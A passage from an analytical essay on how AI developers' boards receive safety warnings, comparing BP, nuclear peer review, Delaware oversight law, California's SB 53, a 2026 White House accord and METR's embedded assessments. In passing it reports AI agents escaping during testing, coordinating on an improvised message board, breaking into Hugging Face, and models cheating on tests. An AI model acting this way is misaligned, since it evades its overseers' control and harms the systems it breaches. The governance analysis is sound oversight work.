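Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of what OpenAI did not publish itself comes from leaks or former staff. Other developers may lose fewer warnings, or outsiders may know less about them.

| Filter | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading measure | Changed in form | Tests address the right danger but can understate it, and models can cheat |
| Reporting line | Plausible but unproven | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate appoints the advisory group and can overrule it; no known case of a warning lost this way |
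| Screening at the lowest level | Seen | OpenAI's own account of signs missed in May and June 2026 |
| Fear of speaking | Seen in 2024 | Exit agreements and anonymous signatures; rules have since improved |
| Paper compliance | Plausible but unproven | Weak frameworks and one broken promise, but little evidence of how boards use the documents |
| Softening in summaries | Plausible but unproven | One disputed account; no published board papers to compare with test results |

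## Whether the industrial remedies work for AI developers

AI developers have begun to adopt older industries' remedies for lost warnings, such as a board safety committee or an outside inspector. These remedies can bring directors information that managers would otherwise have stopped, and they can give someone the power to halt dangerous work. After the Texas City explosion, BP mostly improved the information its directors received, and five years later it had a second disaster.

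### BP between Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

When the Baker panel reported in January 2007, BP promised to carry out its recommendations. The board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee became the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. On the panel's advice, BP also appointed an independent expert for five years to check its progress. It chose Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had sat on the panel. Wilson reported to the board every year, which gave the directors information about the refineries that did not depend on refinery managers.

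Wilson could not shut down a refinery or order a repair. In October 2009 the US workplace safety agency proposed a then-record $87 million fine against BP, largely because the company had not fixed hazards at Texas City that it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP contested the charges.

On 20 April 2010 gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that BP had hired from Transocean, killing eleven people. Hours earlier, workers had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. BP's supervisors on the rig and Transocean's crew decided that the pressure had a harmless cause and that the well had passed the test, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the national commission that investigated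 the spill.

No reporting system could have carried that reading to the directors in London in time. BP's reforms could have helped only by making its drilling business more careful beforehand, and they hardly touched it. Wilson's remit covered the five US refineries because the Baker panel had studied those. Hopkins found in a second book on BP, *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), that the company's new measure of process safety was also designed for refineries. It counted escapes of oil and gas but left out kicks, unplanned flows of fluid into the well, which are the better early sign in drilling. Executives from both companies were visiting the rig on the day of the explosion, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury.

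BP treated Texas City as a lesson only about refineries, much as it had treated the Grangemouth incidents as separate events. An AI developer could draw a similarly narrow lesson from an accident. Many of OpenAI's changes since the Hugging Face breach concern agents that escape during testing, and a board committee that followed only those changes could miss other risks.

After Deepwater Horizon, BP set up a central safety department with staff in each business who could stop work and who did not report to that business's managers. It also gave a board seat to Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors and served on the Baker panel. BP has had no disaster on that scale since, although a fire at its Toledo refinery killed two workers in 2022. Accidents this large are so rare that this record is weak evidence that the new arrangements work.

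### Peer review in nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends out inspection teams that include staff from other plants, and it grades each plant it visits. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private yearly meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. *Deep Water* describes the system at length because the commission wanted the oil industry to build something similar.

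Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes what happened when a chief executive resisted. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the government's regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January the institute sent the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its senior management, and this time the directors saw it too. The chairman and the president left within months. The institute had much more influence once it was writing to people who could replace the chief executive, though the plant's closure probably helped too.

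Emergency shutdowns, one sign of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to well under one a year by 2000. Peer review may have contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies lose money whenever a reactor stops. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had come close to an accident in 1977, found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. Neither the institute's visits nor the regulator's inspections had caught it. At Fukushima, the worldwide body's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran the plant. The body added aspects of design and preparation for severe accidents to its reviews only after the meltdowns.

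AI developers do not inspect one another, and a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would learn things that Google could use. An outside body trusted by several developers might do the inspections instead. It would also need the backing of a regulator like the industry's, which can close a plant when persuasion fails.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have defined what directors must do to stay informed. The duty is named after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they fail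 to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

Courts usually dismissed shareholders' claims that directors had failed to oversee their company until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder used the right under Delaware law to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes. According to the lawsuit, tests had repeatedly found listeria in Blue Bell's factories and managers knew, but the minutes recorded no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must report such results.

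Blue Bell's directors answered that the company had cleaning manuals and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. A lower court accepted this and dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in an opinion by Leo Strine, then its chief justice, who now writes about how companies should govern AI. Strine reasoned that the manuals and inspections were management's arrangements and did not show that the board had made its own effort. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the directors had to at least try to monitor it. The case settled for $60 million before anyone had proved the allegations. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety.

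The danger from its models is surely as central to an AI developer as listeria is to Blue Bell. A closer precedent, however, favored the directors. In 2020 SolarWinds, a software company, learned that hackers had used its product to reach thousands of its customers. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years, and that a committee briefed on the subject had never reported back. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022, ruling that the committee's silence was poor practice but not bad faith, and that the company had not broken any cybersecurity law that the directors should have been monitoring.

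Until recently, AI developers could have made the same defence, because few laws governed the safety of their models. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that never checked whether its company followed its framework would look more like Blue Bell's board than SolarWinds'.

Even then, the duty gives directors an incentive to keep bad news from reaching them. A board whose safety committee meets regularly has almost certainly satisfied the first part of the test, and after that its members risk liability mainly for warnings they knew about. A 2023 decision about McDonald's partly corrects this by extending the duty to senior executives, who must pass serious warnings up. However, only shareholders can bring these claims, they can do so only after the event, and any damages go to the company rather than the people it harmed. *Caremark*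 gives boards a reason to open a route for warnings, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, and no AI developer's directors are publicly known to have lost such a case. It also doesn't cover SpaceX, which owns xAI, because SpaceX is a Texas company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

BP's safety committee could question executives, but management still decided how refineries were run. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power. Stokel-Walker reports that, besides halting a release, it can demand changes to safety procedures under the October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation at the same time, obtained a further condition that the commercial company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

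The committee's power to stop a release is the clearest that any of the remedies provides. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model responsible. The committee could have used its authority over safety procedures to suspend the tests, but only if someone had told it about the agents' message board in May or the alert in June. That authority does not give the staff who saw those signs a way to report to the committee, and management still prepares much of what a committee like this reads.

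Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Unlike the directors of BP and Pike River, he knows the hazard first-hand and can read an evaluation and notice which test is missing, so he may be harder to reassure.

Christiano also said in a statement on the appointment that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director who has said this publicly will find it easier to object later. Tallarita might still worry that Christiano is not distant enough from the people the committee oversees, many of whom come from the same small research community.

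Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It is too early to judge the committee by that standard. No one outside OpenAI can read the committee's minutes, and it is not publicly known to have halted a release. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that the company can stop, but they don't show that the committee made it do so. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to tell how well such a company is governed because it has to disclose so little.

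### Anonymous reports under California law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some employees an anonymous way to reach directors. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Every quarter, the company must give its officers and directors the reports and its responses. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

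These terms address several of BP's filters. Anonymity reduces the fear of speaking up. Directors are entitled to the reports themselves, so a summary that omits the worst case would not be enough. The exception for people accused of wrongdoing makes it harder for an executive to use the channel to identify a critic. The statute does not require an outsider to run the channel, so a manager could still withhold a report. That would be unlawful, whereas a refinery manager at BP could keep an audit finding from the board without breaking any rule.

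However, the route is open only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must believe in good faith either that the company has broken the act or that it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 could hardly have claimed such a danger. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring would have had a better case.

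A quarterly report can also arrive too late. Agents began breaking into Hugging Face 46 days after the May sighting. If a company shares reports every 91 days, and a worry is equally likely to arise at any point between reports, directors have about a 50% chance of hearing of it within 46 days. For the alert of 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, the chance falls to about 15%. A company can share urgent reports sooner, but the act doesn't require it to.

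SB 53 gives employees and directors no new power to halt a release. There is also no public record yet of what employees have reported through the reporting channel. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports. This may show whether people are using the law's protections, but perhaps not what directors did with the reports they received.

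### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a short safety agreement with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and describes its four layers of control.

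First, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This includes making sure they do not hack into systems. A separate internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outsider also assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure the problems are fixed.

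In principle, this arrangement corrects a specific fault at BP, where auditors reported to the manager of the refinery they had inspected. If the internal checkers, the outside evaluator and the staff running the controls all report to the committee, no single executive can easily block all three. The committee's duty to see that problems are fixed also helps prevent them from being marked as fixed before the work is done, but only if the committee asks for proof, which BP's directors did not do.

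The four layers do not give the committee power to stop a release, and they leave the signatories to enforce the agreement on themselves. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A committee could be formally independent and still weak at a company such as Meta, whose founder has held most of the votes.

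The signatories and their critics disagree about what the accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei stressed it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Brockman signed the accord on the day The New York Times reported how OpenAI executives had responded to employees' warnings about poor monitoring. He was reportedly one of the executives they had warned.

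A voluntary promise may still have some legal effect. If a board publicly agreed to set up a safety committee and never did, it would have a harder time persuading a Delaware court that it had tried. The accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer and some right to publish. Amodei proposed embedded assessors for the whole industry in September 2026, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment. Boero's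 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Assessors can read the private evidence and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. It works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture.

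OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR and three other assessors. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for AI than it would for a refinery, because the company may release a model before the report on it appears.

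METR now works inside two competing developers, so its position is somewhat like the nuclear institute's. It can recognize a problem at one company that it has already seen at the other, but its duty to keep each company's secrets will limit what it can pass on.

The first detailed record of such an arrangement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free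 use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Using the company's main benchmark index, METR calculated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

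Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Redactions mattered much less in METR's exercise at four developers earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

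Anthropic's reason for the redactions does not apply to its own directors, who are not competitors. They could read the full version, or one director could read it for the rest, as directors with security clearances do at defence contractors. If they rely on the published version, they will know METR's verdict but be unable to question most of the evidence for it.

The assessment also shows why access is useful. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR could read, gave a less certain estimate. The central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of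 the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This is an example of a summary being softened, the filter for which there was otherwise little evidence at AI developers. The case is mild, because the public sentence may have been true and the doubts were about a single number. It also concerns what Anthropic told the public, and nothing published shows which version its directors read. Still, an outsider found the softening within three months by comparing two versions of a document. The Baker panel made the same kind of comparison with BP's safety papers, but only after an explosion.

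METR also disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement is public, so Anthropic's managers cannot keep it from the directors.

Critics doubt that METR can do much more than this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is too close to the industry, too small, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.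 Staffing is also a fair objection, since two and a half full-time assessors for Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees is about one for every 2,000.

The comparison with banking is weaker than Amodei suggests, because bank supervisors have legal powers and METR does not. Even legal powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to resolve them.

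An embedded assessor therefore gives information a way past managers, who can restrict it but cannot cut it off unnoticed, at least while the arrangement lasts. The assessor has no power to stop a release, so its findings help only if a director, a regulator or the public acts on them. Wilson had no such power at BP either, but had a five-year term and reported to the board. AI developers could offer their assessors the same terms, and let only the independent directors end the arrangement early.
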